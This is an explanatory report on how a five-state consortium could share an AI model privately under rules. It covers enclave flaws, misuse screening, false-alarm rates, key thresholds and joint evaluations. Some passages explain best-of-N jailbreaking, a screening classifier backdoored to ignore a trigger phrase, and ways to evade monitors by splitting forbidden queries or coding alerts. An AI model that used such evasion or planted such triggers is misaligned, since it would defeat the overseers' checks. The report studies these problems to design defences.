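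At NEAR AI, the flaw was in the program inside the TEE. The software that served the model had an administrative function that could run new code, and NEAR AI had never set a password for it. A second program was supposed to block outside requests, but it was also flawed. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker got through both and ran malicious code. The TEE worked as designed throughout, because an attestation identifies a program but can't show whether it is safe. Volunteer reviewers had noted the missing password in August, but hadn't realised that the function could run code or that the other program would let a request through.

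Venice, a company that resells inference from such providers, had a flaw in how it returned answers. The user's software used a header, which travels outside the encrypted message, to send the key for encrypting the answer. Venice's server rewrote this header on every request, so a dishonest employee, or anyone who broke into that server, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed the flaw, including one by Miller.

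The consortium could avoid Venice's mistake by putting the reply key inside the encrypted query, as in the steps above. It could avoid Phala's by having every member's software reject any server that is not in full protected mode. An attack like the one on NEAR AI is harder to prevent, because that depends on finding the flaw first. Miller knows of no professional audit of these companies' software, apart from a 2025 audit of a shared component.

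Professional audits find many problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 that the security company found in Meta's system before launch, eight of them serious. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

Several of the serious problems involved things the measurement did not cover. The system loaded some settings after the processor had measured the software, so a malicious insider could have used them to make the enclave run other code while the attestation stayed valid. The measurement also left out the descriptions of the machine's hardware, which the host supplies. The attestation also lacked a fresh random number from the user, so anyone who broke into one enclave once could have kept its report and keys and used them to pose as a genuine server indefinitely.

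In the consortium, A would be the insider. It supplies the settings, the hardware descriptions and the network, so the members have to measure all of them or treat them as hostile.

Outsiders noticed some of these problems because they could examine Venice's and NEAR AI's code. A similar flaw in software that nobody outside can read might go unnoticed for much longer, so these cases don't show that the more open systems are less safe than Apple's or Google's.

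### A host with the machines in hand

Designers originally built TEEs to protect against a dishonest administrator who controls a machine's software but doesn't take the machine apart. Commercial data centres use cameras and locked cages against physical tampering, but these don't protect C if the guards work for A.

Researchers have published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's TEEs. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and Meta had to add its own controls over which processors to trust. Gloria Z considers such attacks comparatively easy for a state trying to evade a treaty. A could also prepare machines before the inspectors saw them.

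The industry's aim is more modest than C's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote a definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, under which the protection should make reading the data "not an economically or logically viable attack". A laboratory and a year's work may cost too much for a thief who wants credit-card numbers, but a government that wants to read its rivals' questions can easily afford them.

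Software outside the enclave can also attack it, either by exploiting the shortcuts that processors take to run faster or by inferring information from a program's timing or power use. Chip makers fix many of these flaws with new firmware, so C must check the firmware version in each attestation and reject outdated versions. The WhatsApp audit found that Meta's system had checked the version reported by the firmware itself, which compromised firmware could have falsified, instead of the value that AMD had signed.

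A successful attack would do more damage to the consortium than a failure of any one cryptographic tool. If A extracted a chip's signing key, it could sign attestations for software the chip never ran. It could then read C's queries, skip the weapons filter for an ally, swap the model and obtain the key to the weights. The other members would keep receiving valid attestations and might never find out.

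Older queries could also be at risk. In *OpenPcc*, each machine keeps one key pair for as long as it runs. If A recorded the encrypted traffic and later extracted the private key, it could read what members had sent under that key pair. The enclave can limit the damage by using a new key for every query and erasing it afterwards, provided A doesn't break into the enclave while the key still exists.

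Guarding the site jointly would make physical attacks much harder, but the inspectors would have to watch the machines from delivery onwards.

### The chip maker and its government

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that a TEE separates whoever runs a chip from whoever secures it. This works well for a hospital that rents a server, because the chip maker has little reason to help the cloud company read medical records. But states that rely on a TEE for an agreement must also trust the chip maker and the government that can give it orders.

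C accepts an attestation because a certificate links the chip to its maker. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can use the maker's keys can, in principle, produce valid attestations for any software, even without the chip. A government could secretly demand the maker's help, or its intelligence service could steal the keys. The maker could also have put a weakness into the hardware, and outsiders can hardly check for one because chip design and manufacture are mostly secret.

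Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, subject to American law. If A were the United States, C would have to trust that A had never obtained help from any of them. If the United States were not one of the five members, it might still be able to read everyone's questions.

Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to depend only on makers based in one country. Adding another maker doesn't by itself solve this. If the consortium used an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU, both chips would handle the query in readable form, and a weakness in either could expose it, so C would have to trust both companies. To divide the trust, it would have to split the query between machines from different makers and have them compute by MPC, which would bring back the delays TEEs were meant to avoid.

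Hardware from two makers is more useful for checking that the rules are followed than for keeping queries private. The members could run the same query on both makers' hardware and compare the answers, so A would have to defeat both systems in the same way. But each query could then leak from either system.

The members could also demand chips whose designs they can read. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security parts of a chip, and some commercial products already contain such parts. Gloria Z thinks the biggest missing piece is hardware that outsiders can audit, and that open designs are the way to get it. Open designs would let C's engineers look for a back door, but the engineers would still need a way to tell whether the chips in A's racks follow those designs.

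### Objections from privacy advocates

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects to relying on TEEs for AI in messaging apps. In its article *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) note that encrypted messaging now offers a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read the messages. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on a user's own device, but they question whether a TEE solves the privacy problem when the AI runs on the company's server.

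*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, particularly when the adversary is as powerful as Meta. It recommends running the AI locally.

Both objections apply more strongly to A, which has the machines, as Meta does, and also has an intelligence service. C could follow the advice for its most sensitive questions by putting them to a weaker model at home, but it would still need the shared model for the rest.

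### Why it is still the practical choice

TEEs are currently the only way to keep queries private on a very large model at normal speed. The consortium could run a model of over 200 billion weights, with long documents and lengthy reasoning, and lose a few percent of its capacity. FHE would take hours to produce one short answer from a model that size. *OpenPcc* and Gloria Z consider TEEs far more practical.

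TEEs also protect C's questions from many people other than A's intelligence service. Without one, any administrator with the right password, or a criminal who broke into the data centre's network, could copy the questions, and A's courts might demand them. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* mentions a lawsuit in which the New York Times obtained an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. If the enclave erases each query and A never holds a readable copy, A's contractor has no readable queries to give a court.

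The same hardware can screen for misuse, which encryption makes difficult. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that such technology can improve both privacy and safety.

A TEE can also guard the weights, which A could otherwise use in secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing for models that the most capable states might try to steal. RAND's conditions include protection against physical attacks, encryption keys that never leave the TEE, and audited code.

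An attestation covers only the enclave that produced it. Gloria Z warns that the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine beside the approved one, with a different model or no monitoring, and that neither would detect the other. The key server prevents the second machine from decrypting the agreed weights, but that machine could still run an unencrypted copy that A had kept.

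## Can software look for misuse without showing anyone the queries?

An enclave has to decrypt C's query to run the model on it, so a program in the same enclave can check the query for misuse. In automatic screening, such a program reads the queries and people see only its alerts. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced versions of this for business customers in 2026.

A filter that judges each query separately can miss a plan that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question could come from a researcher, but together they suggest a planned cyberattack.

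A program can connect the two questions only if some record of the first still exists when the second arrives. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), makes this point about OpenAI's system. So someone has to store the queries or something derived from them.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Some of OpenAI's business customers have "zero data retention", which means that OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, announced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests while keeping this promise. The rollout began on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, describes how the storage works, and OpenAI explains in a newsletter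 what happens to the data after analysis. Together they give these steps:

1. A classifier reads each request and refers suspicious ones for storage. A sampling rule selects some of the others.
2. The system encrypts each selected prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. The customer must not delete them earlier.
3. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copies.
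4. Automated systems examine related records together and then discard the content.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert.

Customers can add their own encryption key so that OpenAI's key alone can't open the records. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the records on its own servers under keys that the customer controls.

The selection in step 1 could miss a plan that an attacker carefully splits across several requests. If the rule samples 5% of the requests that look innocent, and the attacker uses ten such requests, the system has about a 9% chance of storing at least two of them. The consortium sends so few queries that it could store them all.

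A customer can investigate an alert using its own records. To appeal, it can choose to share relevant information with OpenAI, which may include the content the system was protecting. The one exception to the privacy promise is that OpenAI keeps images its software flags as apparent child sexual abuse material, and people review them, because US law requires the company to report such material. A's parliament could create a similar duty for other subjects, and the members would need to rule this out before building anything on A's territory.

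Alerts can have consequences without anyone reading a prompt. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the rules for GPT-5, an earlier model. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

A company's software can still read data that its employees can't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that the software has to unlock the records to scan them, and that neither company had explained how this would work when they announced their plans. Neither had published its criteria for unsafe activity or any independent audit. C would at least need to see an attestation that the screening runs inside an enclave, since A could otherwise read whatever the software reads.

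### The dispute over retention

Anthropic had started with a different rule. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, and customers with zero retention had to give that up to use these models. Anthropic's reason, given in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests". Examples include state espionage and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

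By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic expected its data-logging requirement to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, but considered it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A week later, OpenAI replied, without naming Anthropic, that for many organisations such rules conflict with "their security obligations or commitments to the people they serve".

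Both companies thus agree that software must look at requests together. In Gogia's view, reported by CBINEWS, they disagreed about who should hold the evidence: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal read OpenAI's announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Some of them had good reason to be unhappy. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on one of the new models because doing so would have exposed the questions.

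Anthropic soon moved closer to OpenAI's position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the records can stay in the customer's cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff. The scheme entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule remains the default for the strongest models, although eligible customers can temporarily use some of them with zero retention.

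| | Anthropic's default rule | Anthropic's new scheme | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer; OpenAI storage is in development |
| Which company staff can read them | A few approved reviewers, after a flag | None, if the customer chooses fully automated review | None, except for suspected child abuse images |
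| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides on penalties from the category and severity |

### When the customer is the suspect

These schemes suit a company that wants to catch a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen password or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. In the consortium, C itself may be breaking the weapons rule, so an alert that goes only to C would achieve nothing. The inspectorate, as well as C, has to receive the category and severity.

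C could still store its own records, which would keep them out of reach of A's courts. But C might delete or replace the incriminating ones. To prevent this, the enclave can compare each record with the commitment in the log and refuse new queries from C while any record is missing. For a 30-day window, C would have to keep at most 3,000 queries and their answers, or about 60 megabytes if each query and each answer takes 10 kilobytes.

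A state can also wait longer than a criminal. If the program checks the last 30 days of queries, C can ask one part of a forbidden question every five weeks. A longer window would catch more of this, but it would leave more queries in storage for somebody to steal. If B and D divide a plan, the program can detect it only by checking both members' records together, so both would have to accept an enclave that holds queries from several states.

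### Why almost every alert would be false

Suppose the members send 182,500 queries a year and 20 of them break the weapons rule. The screening program detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent queries. It then produces

- 0.95 × 20 = 19 true alerts, and
- 0.01 × 182,480 ≈ 1,825 false ones.

Only 19 of the 1,844 alerts are true, or about one in 97. The program makes few mistakes per query, but innocent queries outnumber violations by more than 9,000 to one. The share of true alerts therefore depends mainly on the false-alarm rate:

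| False alarms per innocent query | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,825 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 182 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 51% |

Real classifiers can do worse than the example. Llama Guard's 1.8% rate of wrong refusals would mean about 3,285 false alerts a year. Llama Guard would probably also catch far fewer than 95% of violations, because a member that wants to break the rule will write its prompts to avoid detection.

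A company can resolve a false alert by asking an employee what happened, but in the consortium each alert accuses a state. An honest member that uses its full quota would face about one accusation a day, and under a rule like OpenAI's for GPT-5 it might soon lose access. Inspectors who see five alerts a day, nearly all false, would probably stop taking them seriously and overlook the 19 real ones. Any of C's 365 false alerts a year could also give A a pretext for suspending C, and a guilty member could plausibly dismiss a true alert as another error.

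An alert is therefore weak evidence of a violation, but it still helps inspectors choose which queries to read. If they opened every query that caused an alert, they would read about 365 of C's innocent questions a year, the same number as if they opened 1% of all queries at random. But they would find 19 of the 20 violations, compared with an average of 0.2 through random inspection.

### Apple's threshold

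A system can avoid acting on a single error by revealing nothing until there are several alerts. In August 2021, Apple announced such a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that iPhone users upload to its iCloud storage.

The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo that stays the same after small changes such as resizing, and compare it with a hidden list of fingerprints. It would then upload a small encrypted copy of the photo with one share of a key that had been split by Shamir's method. Apple could extract the share only if the photo matched the list. Until about 30 photos matched, Apple could read none of them. It would then have enough shares to reconstruct the key and decrypt the matching photos, which staff would review before reporting anyone.

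Apple estimated that the system had less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account. Privacy groups and security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to add other images, such as political posters, to a list that users couldn't read. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had made two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance.

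The threshold worked in theory because false matches with known images are very rare. Apple found three in a test on 100 million ordinary photos. Judging the subject of a new question is much harder. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest member would reach 30 alerts in about a month.

A daily threshold would do better. Suppose the inspectorate learns of alerts only when one member causes at least five in a day. If false alarms occur at random, an honest member that sends 100 queries a day has about a 0.3% chance of reaching five alerts that day, or about six false accusations a year across the consortium. In practice, however, false alarms would come in bunches. If C's health ministry spent a day asking about radiation injuries, it might cause dozens. A member that knew about the threshold could also evade it by asking its 20 forbidden questions on 20 different days.

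### Who writes the screening rules

Whoever writes the program decides what counts as misuse. A could add a category for questions about its navy, or make the program ignore its ally's queries. Apple's critics had the same worry, so Apple promised to use only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes cryptographic checks for such lists. Outside groups can certify that they approved the hidden list, and the operator can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on it. Users also eventually learn about false matches.

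The consortium could apply the idea to a hidden list of forbidden terms or documents:

1. Inspectors from each member examine the list and sign a commitment to it if they approve.
2. The enclave loads only a list that matches a commitment with enough signatures. Without an enclave, whoever does the matching would have to prove in zero knowledge that it used the committed list.
3. If C suspects that "harbour" is on the list, it can ask for a proof that it isn't, made with the sorted-list method described earlier.

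The members would have to limit such requests, because a failure to prove that "tritium" is absent reveals that it is present. They must also choose how many members have to sign each new entry. If two signatures are enough, A and one ally can add whatever they like, but if all five members must sign, any member can block an entry that would catch its own misuse.

Members may not want to show one another their lists, because each list would reveal what its author knows about weapons. They could instead use MPC to find the entries that appear on at least three of the five lists and load only those.

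A list catches only what is on it, so the weapons rule also needs a classifier. Signatures show that the members approved a particular file, but not what the classifier inside it will do. Whoever trained it could have taught it to ignore any query that contains a certain odd phrase, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that phrase. To protect against this, three members could each train a separate classifier, and the enclave could raise an alert only when at least two of the classifiers flag a query. No single member could then cause or suppress an alert, although two allied members still could.

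The enclave should restrict alerts to a fixed set of categories and severity levels, as in OpenAI's design, because a program that could write free text could copy C's query into the alert. Even then, a dishonest programmer could make the program send "chemical, low severity" as a code meaning that C had asked about harbours. C should receive a copy of every alert about its own queries, so that it can notice when harmless questions keep causing strange alerts.

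Tetali lists software updates and incidents among the challenges for private safety systems. People keep finding new ways to evade a classifier, so its developers have to keep changing it, and each change is a chance to add a subject for it to flag. The enclave could help by running the old and new versions on the past month's stored queries and reporting only how many verdicts change for each member. If the new version flagged 40 more of C's queries and none of anyone else's, C would have grounds to object before the update took effect. In an emergency, the members might not have time to argue first, so they could agree that an urgent update expires after a few days unless enough of them sign it.

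### Contesting an alert without opening the query

C could answer an occasional false alert by showing the inspectors the query, but doing this every day would reveal much of what it wants to keep secret.

A second program could review appeals. With about five alerts a day, the members could use a much larger and slower model for appeals than for screening. It would run in an enclave, read the query along with a confidential explanation from C, and report only whether the alert stands. If it had the same error rates as the first program and the two programs' errors were unrelated, 18 true alerts and 18 false ones would remain each year, or about seven per member. But when one model wrongly flags an innocent question, another often will too. If the second program repeated half of the first one's false alarms, more than 900 would remain each year. C could also write its explanation to manipulate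 the model.

C could open only part of the query. It would commit to each sentence separately, with a different salt for each, and open the one that caused the alert. The enclave would have to identify that sentence to the inspectors, or C could open a more innocent one. This might settle a dispute over a single word such as "centrifuge". It would help much less if the alert came from the whole text, or from a pattern across several weeks of queries. A zero-knowledge proof that the query contains no listed term has the same weakness.

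For the few alerts that survive an appeal, the members could let one person read the query, for example a specialist from a country outside the consortium whom both C and the inspectorate accept. The specialist would read it in a closed room, without making a copy or bringing a telephone, and report only whether it broke the rule. C would still have to show its query to one person, but not to its rivals. C might accept this seven times a year, but probably not 180 times.

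## How would the tools be combined, and who would hold the keys?

A specialist can read a sealed query only if somebody with a key unlocks it, and whoever can unlock one query may be able to unlock them all. Other keys are used to start the model or approve new software, so the members also have to agree on who holds those.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, which help to show what a combined system has to cover. For the consortium they would mean:

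- Input privacy: A can run the model on C's query without reading it.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from published totals or alerts to C's query.
- Input verification: the inspectors can confirm that a query came from a member with quota left and passed the filter.
- Output verification: C can confirm that the agreed model produced the answer.
- Flow governance: nobody can change these arrangements without the agreed approval.

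For flow governance, their everyday comparison is a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys.

South's thesis combines zero-knowledge proofs, MPC, TEEs and credentials. It uses verification to confirm both that a service keeps data confidential and that its audit trail is accurate and complete, even when the contents are hidden. In the consortium, attestation would verify confidentiality, and a witnessed log would provide much of the assurance about the audit trail.

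### One query from start to finish

Suppose C's transport ministry wants to know how soon its main harbour could reopen after an earthquake. The model runs in an enclave on A's machines, and the five members share a key for opening old queries.

1. Credential. The ministry attaches one of C's 100 anonymous tokens for the day. The other members learn only that somebody has used a token. Whoever issues the tokens could make extra ones for itself, so the members issue them jointly.
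2. Commitment. C commits to the query, then seals a copy of it and, separately, C's own signature under the members' shared key. A and the witnesses receive all this and learn the time but not the text. C could seal a harmless text instead, so it also sends the enclave the random numbers it used. The enclave repeats the sealing and compares the results.
3. Log entry. A adds the entry, and four members sign the new tree head before the enclave goes any further. A could leave the entry out, but the witnesses have a copy and can refuse to sign. Because the entry comes before the filter, even a refused query leaves a trace.
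4. Compliance check. A filter in the enclave reads the query. C learns whether it passed, and the inspectors learn the category and severity of any alert. C could word a forbidden question so that the filter misses it, and whoever trained the filter could have taught it to ignore certain phrases.
5. Computation. The enclave checks the weights against the agreed commitment and runs the model. A sees how long this takes. A could also attack the chip, which would expose everything inside it.
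6. Sealed answer. The enclave encrypts the answer so that only C can read it, and erases the query. A could withhold the answer, so the witnesses should receive the encrypted copy too. They can then pass it on, or report that it never came.
7. Inspection. Months later, the inspectors pick this entry. Enough key holders cooperate to unseal the query, and a specialist reads it and reports whether it broke the weapons rule. The key holders unseal C's signature only if it did. They could also refuse to cooperate, or open entries in secret.

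C may also need to control its own staff and software. South proposes "authenticated delegation", which extends existing login standards so that a user can grant an AI agent limited permissions to act on their behalf, and others can check those permissions. C could allow the transport ministry's agent 20 queries a day and give each ministry its own tokens, so that two ministries never use the same one by accident.

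### Three ways to build it

The consortium could also replace the enclave with servers in all five countries, or keep the enclave and prevent A from starting it alone.

| Design | What stays hidden from whom | Rules it checks | What members must trust | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with a witnessed log | Query and answer from everyone but the sender; A sees timing | All three, for logged queries | The chip maker and its government; the software; A not to break into the chip; whoever runs the server that releases the weights' key | A few percent above an unprotected model |
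| MPC among the members, with compliance proofs | Query and answer from the other four members, even if they collude; the weights from every member | Quota and model rule; weapons rule only as far as C can prove that its query passed | For privacy, C's own server; for control of the model, that no full copy of the weights survives | Days to months for one long answer from a very large model |
| Enclave with keys and weights split among the members | As with the ordinary enclave; also the weights from A and from any group too small to unlock them | All three, for logged queries | As with the ordinary enclave, but no single key server; also that too few members collude to unlock the weights, and that no other copy exists | As with the ordinary enclave, plus staff in several capitals at every restart |

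The split-key enclave starts up like the ordinary one, except that no single server holds the key to the weights. Each member holds a share of the key and releases it only after checking the attestation. The enclave then assembles the key in protected memory.

Microsoft researchers have built something similar for databases. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes open-source software for services that run in enclaves on a cloud company's machines, while a consortium decides what those machines may do. If most of the machines fail, the members send shares of a key to a new enclave, which uses them to recover the encrypted data. The framework keeps records and doesn't run language models, but it could manage the tokens, the log and the members' votes. A test service on five machines handled about 64,800 writes per second, far more than the consortium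 would need for its maximum of 500 queries a day.

The framework also guards against A restarting an enclave from old data, which would make used tokens valid again. A machine that crashes must rejoin as a new machine and get the current state from the others, rather than resume from its stored data. The consortium would therefore want these machines in five countries, with only the model at A's site. If more than half the machines fail at once, the service can recover from a single copy of the log, but it may lose recent entries. The recovered service has a new identity, so members can tell that a recovery took place.

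Splitting the key makes it much harder for A to start an unapproved copy of the model. It doesn't help if A breaks into the chip while the enclave is running, because the complete key and the weights are then in A's building. To prevent that exposure, the members would have to keep the weights split during the computation, as in the MPC design. Andreoletti and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which adding cryptography reduces the trust placed in hardware but takes more computing.

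For everyday questions, the split-key enclave seems the best of the three because it restrains A more than an ordinary enclave does and runs at about the same speed. C could reserve MPC for a few questions that can wait, perhaps with a smaller model.

### Opening one query without assembling the key

The members should use threshold decryption for the key to old queries, so that each key holder does part of the decryption with its own share and never reveals the share. If three inspectors instead combined their shares to rebuild the key, whoever saw it could open every entry in the log.

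Here is a small example with three of five keys. Arithmetic on messages is modulo 23, where powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so arithmetic on keys is modulo 11. The secret key is 4, the constant term of the curve 4 + *x* + *x*². Members A to E hold the curve's values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 6, 10, 5, 2 and 1. The public key is 2⁴ = 16.

1. To seal the number 7, C picks a random number, say 3. It computes 2³ = 8 and a mask, 16³ = 2, and posts 8 and 7 · 2 = 14.
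2. At the inspection, B, D and E each raise 8 to the power of their own share. They get 8¹⁰ = 3, 8² = 18 and 8¹ = 8.
3. Anyone can combine these with public exponents that depend only on which members took part, here 7, 6 and 10. The result is 3⁷ · 18⁶ · 8¹⁰ = 2, which is the mask.
4. Dividing 14 by 2 gives 7.

The three partial results open only this entry, because every other entry has its own random number. With realistic numbers, nobody can feasibly work out a holder's share from its partial result. In practice, C would seal a short key this way and encrypt the text with that key. Each holder would also prove in zero knowledge that it used its real share, because otherwise one holder could spoil the result without being identified.

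If A created the key and handed out the shares, A could open everything alone. The members can avoid this by each choosing a random curve and sending every other member one point on it. Each member adds up its points to get its share. The joint key is the sum of the five curves' constant terms, and nobody knows that sum.

### Three keys or four?

If an inspection requires *k* of *n* keys, any *k* members can read a sealed query, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block an inspection by refusing. With five members, these two numbers always add up to six, so raising the number needed to read a query lowers the number needed to block an inspection.

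The last column below assumes that each key is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Keys required | Members who can block an inspection | Keys the group can afford to lose | Chance that too few keys are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 23% |

If reading a query requires three of the five keys, any three of C's four rivals can read C's queries. If it requires four, all four rivals would have to agree. But requiring four keys also makes it easier for C to block an inspection if it has broken the weapons rule, because it needs only one ally instead of two.

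The best *k* depends on which members are allied. A bloc of *b* members can't read queries on its own if *k* is greater than *b*, and it can't block inspections if *k* is at most *n* − *b*. For a bloc of two among five members, both conditions hold only when *k* is 3. For a bloc of three, no value of *k* meets both conditions. If A, B and D are firm allies, C and E must choose between letting them read every query and letting them block every inspection.

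Requiring all five keys gives every member a veto over inspections of its own queries. The members could try to prevent this by sealing each query under the keys of everyone except the sender, but the list of keys would reveal who sent it. They could instead require every key holder to take part in every inspection and treat a refusal as a breach. A member that refused only when its own queries came up would also reveal that it had sent them.

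Secret openings are harder to prevent. If every member has a copy of the log, three key holders can meet privately and decrypt C's entries without leaving a trace. The members could reduce this risk by giving the sealed copies to a custodian outside the consortium and putting only their hashes in the log. Key holders would then have to ask the custodian for a copy, and the custodian could report every request to C's inspectors.

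Lost keys can do as much damage as hostile members. Howard and colleagues warn that if too many members lose their keys, the consortium can neither govern the service nor recover it after a disaster. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem for licences that states might need to run AI chips. If issuing a licence takes five keys kept in five places, destroying any one of them prevents all future licences. A government could also pretend to have lost its key.

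As long as enough keys remain, their holders can create new shares for everyone. But the old shares still work together unless their holders erase them. Under a three-key rule, if D leaves the consortium with its old share and two others have kept theirs, the three can still open old entries. The members could limit this by using a new key every year and destroying the old sealed copies once the inspection period ends.

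### Who approves a software update?

A software update could bypass all these thresholds. If reading a query takes four keys but changing the enclave's program takes three votes, three members can install a program that sends them every query.

In Howard and colleagues' framework, the members write the voting rules into a program called a constitution. By default, a strict majority can approve new code, which would mean three of the five members. Approval adds the code's measurement to a list, and only machines running listed code can join the service. The members can also give some members a veto, or require different majorities for different actions. All proposals and votes go into the log unencrypted, with the members' signatures.

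The constitution can be changed by a vote, unless it forbids this. The consortium should therefore require at least as many votes to change the code or the constitution as to read a query. But with a four-vote rule, any two members can delay a security update. If A has found a way to exploit the old version, A and one ally have good reason to delay the update.

Requiring more votes to approve a program than to withdraw approval would help. Approval could take four votes, while any two members could withdraw it if the program had a serious flaw. Two members could then also shut down the service without good reason, though the others would see who had done it. Whatever the thresholds, the members must withdraw approval from old versions, or A could restart one whose flaws are now public.

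The members also have to approve more than the program, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question. Approving the prompt would keep A from adding a hidden instruction about its navy. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

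### Trials between organisations

Several organisations have already run joint computations in an enclave without showing each other their data, although none of the trials involved hostile states. Most of this work comes from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, a program for running code on data that the data's owners keep private. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes one OpenMined project with the UK AI Safety Institute and another to study social media recommendation algorithms with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against terrorist content online.

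*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the UK project, a 2024 test with staff from the institute and the AI company Anthropic. The test used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked a real secret. Each side supplied made-up data in place of its own, which let a researcher write the test code without seeing the real data. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, and an enclave with one Nvidia H100 fetched the model and the data, ran the test and shut down.

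The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and most of the remaining time was spent agreeing on what to run. At that rate, approving a day's 500 queries one by one would take the members over 230 hours. They would instead have to approve each version of the software once and let it handle the queries automatically.

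In 2026, Google DeepMind took part in a trial with real secrets on both sides. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model with secret weights, on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, supplied unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts or answers, and the testers could not see the weights.

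The enclave ran code only after both sides had approved it. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power. A party can also hide part of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden part calls only approved functions that can't send data out. A member could use this to keep a filter secret from its rivals.

The trial didn't meet all of these standards. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the testers couldn't check all the code, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the system exactly. Google owned the model and ran the machines, and its own services signed and verified the attestation that helped to confirm the machines were secure. A would be in much the same position, and C would need to be stricter than AVERI was.

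The technical report again names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. It proposes using many connected machines next, because the largest models don't fit on one. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect such tests to be particularly useful for cybersecurity and government bodies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

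Updates also become harder to coordinate with more participants. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists practical problems that academic work has largely overlooked, including how organisations can work together when they update their software at different times. Five governments with separate security reviews would run into this problem constantly.

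### A site that no member controls alone

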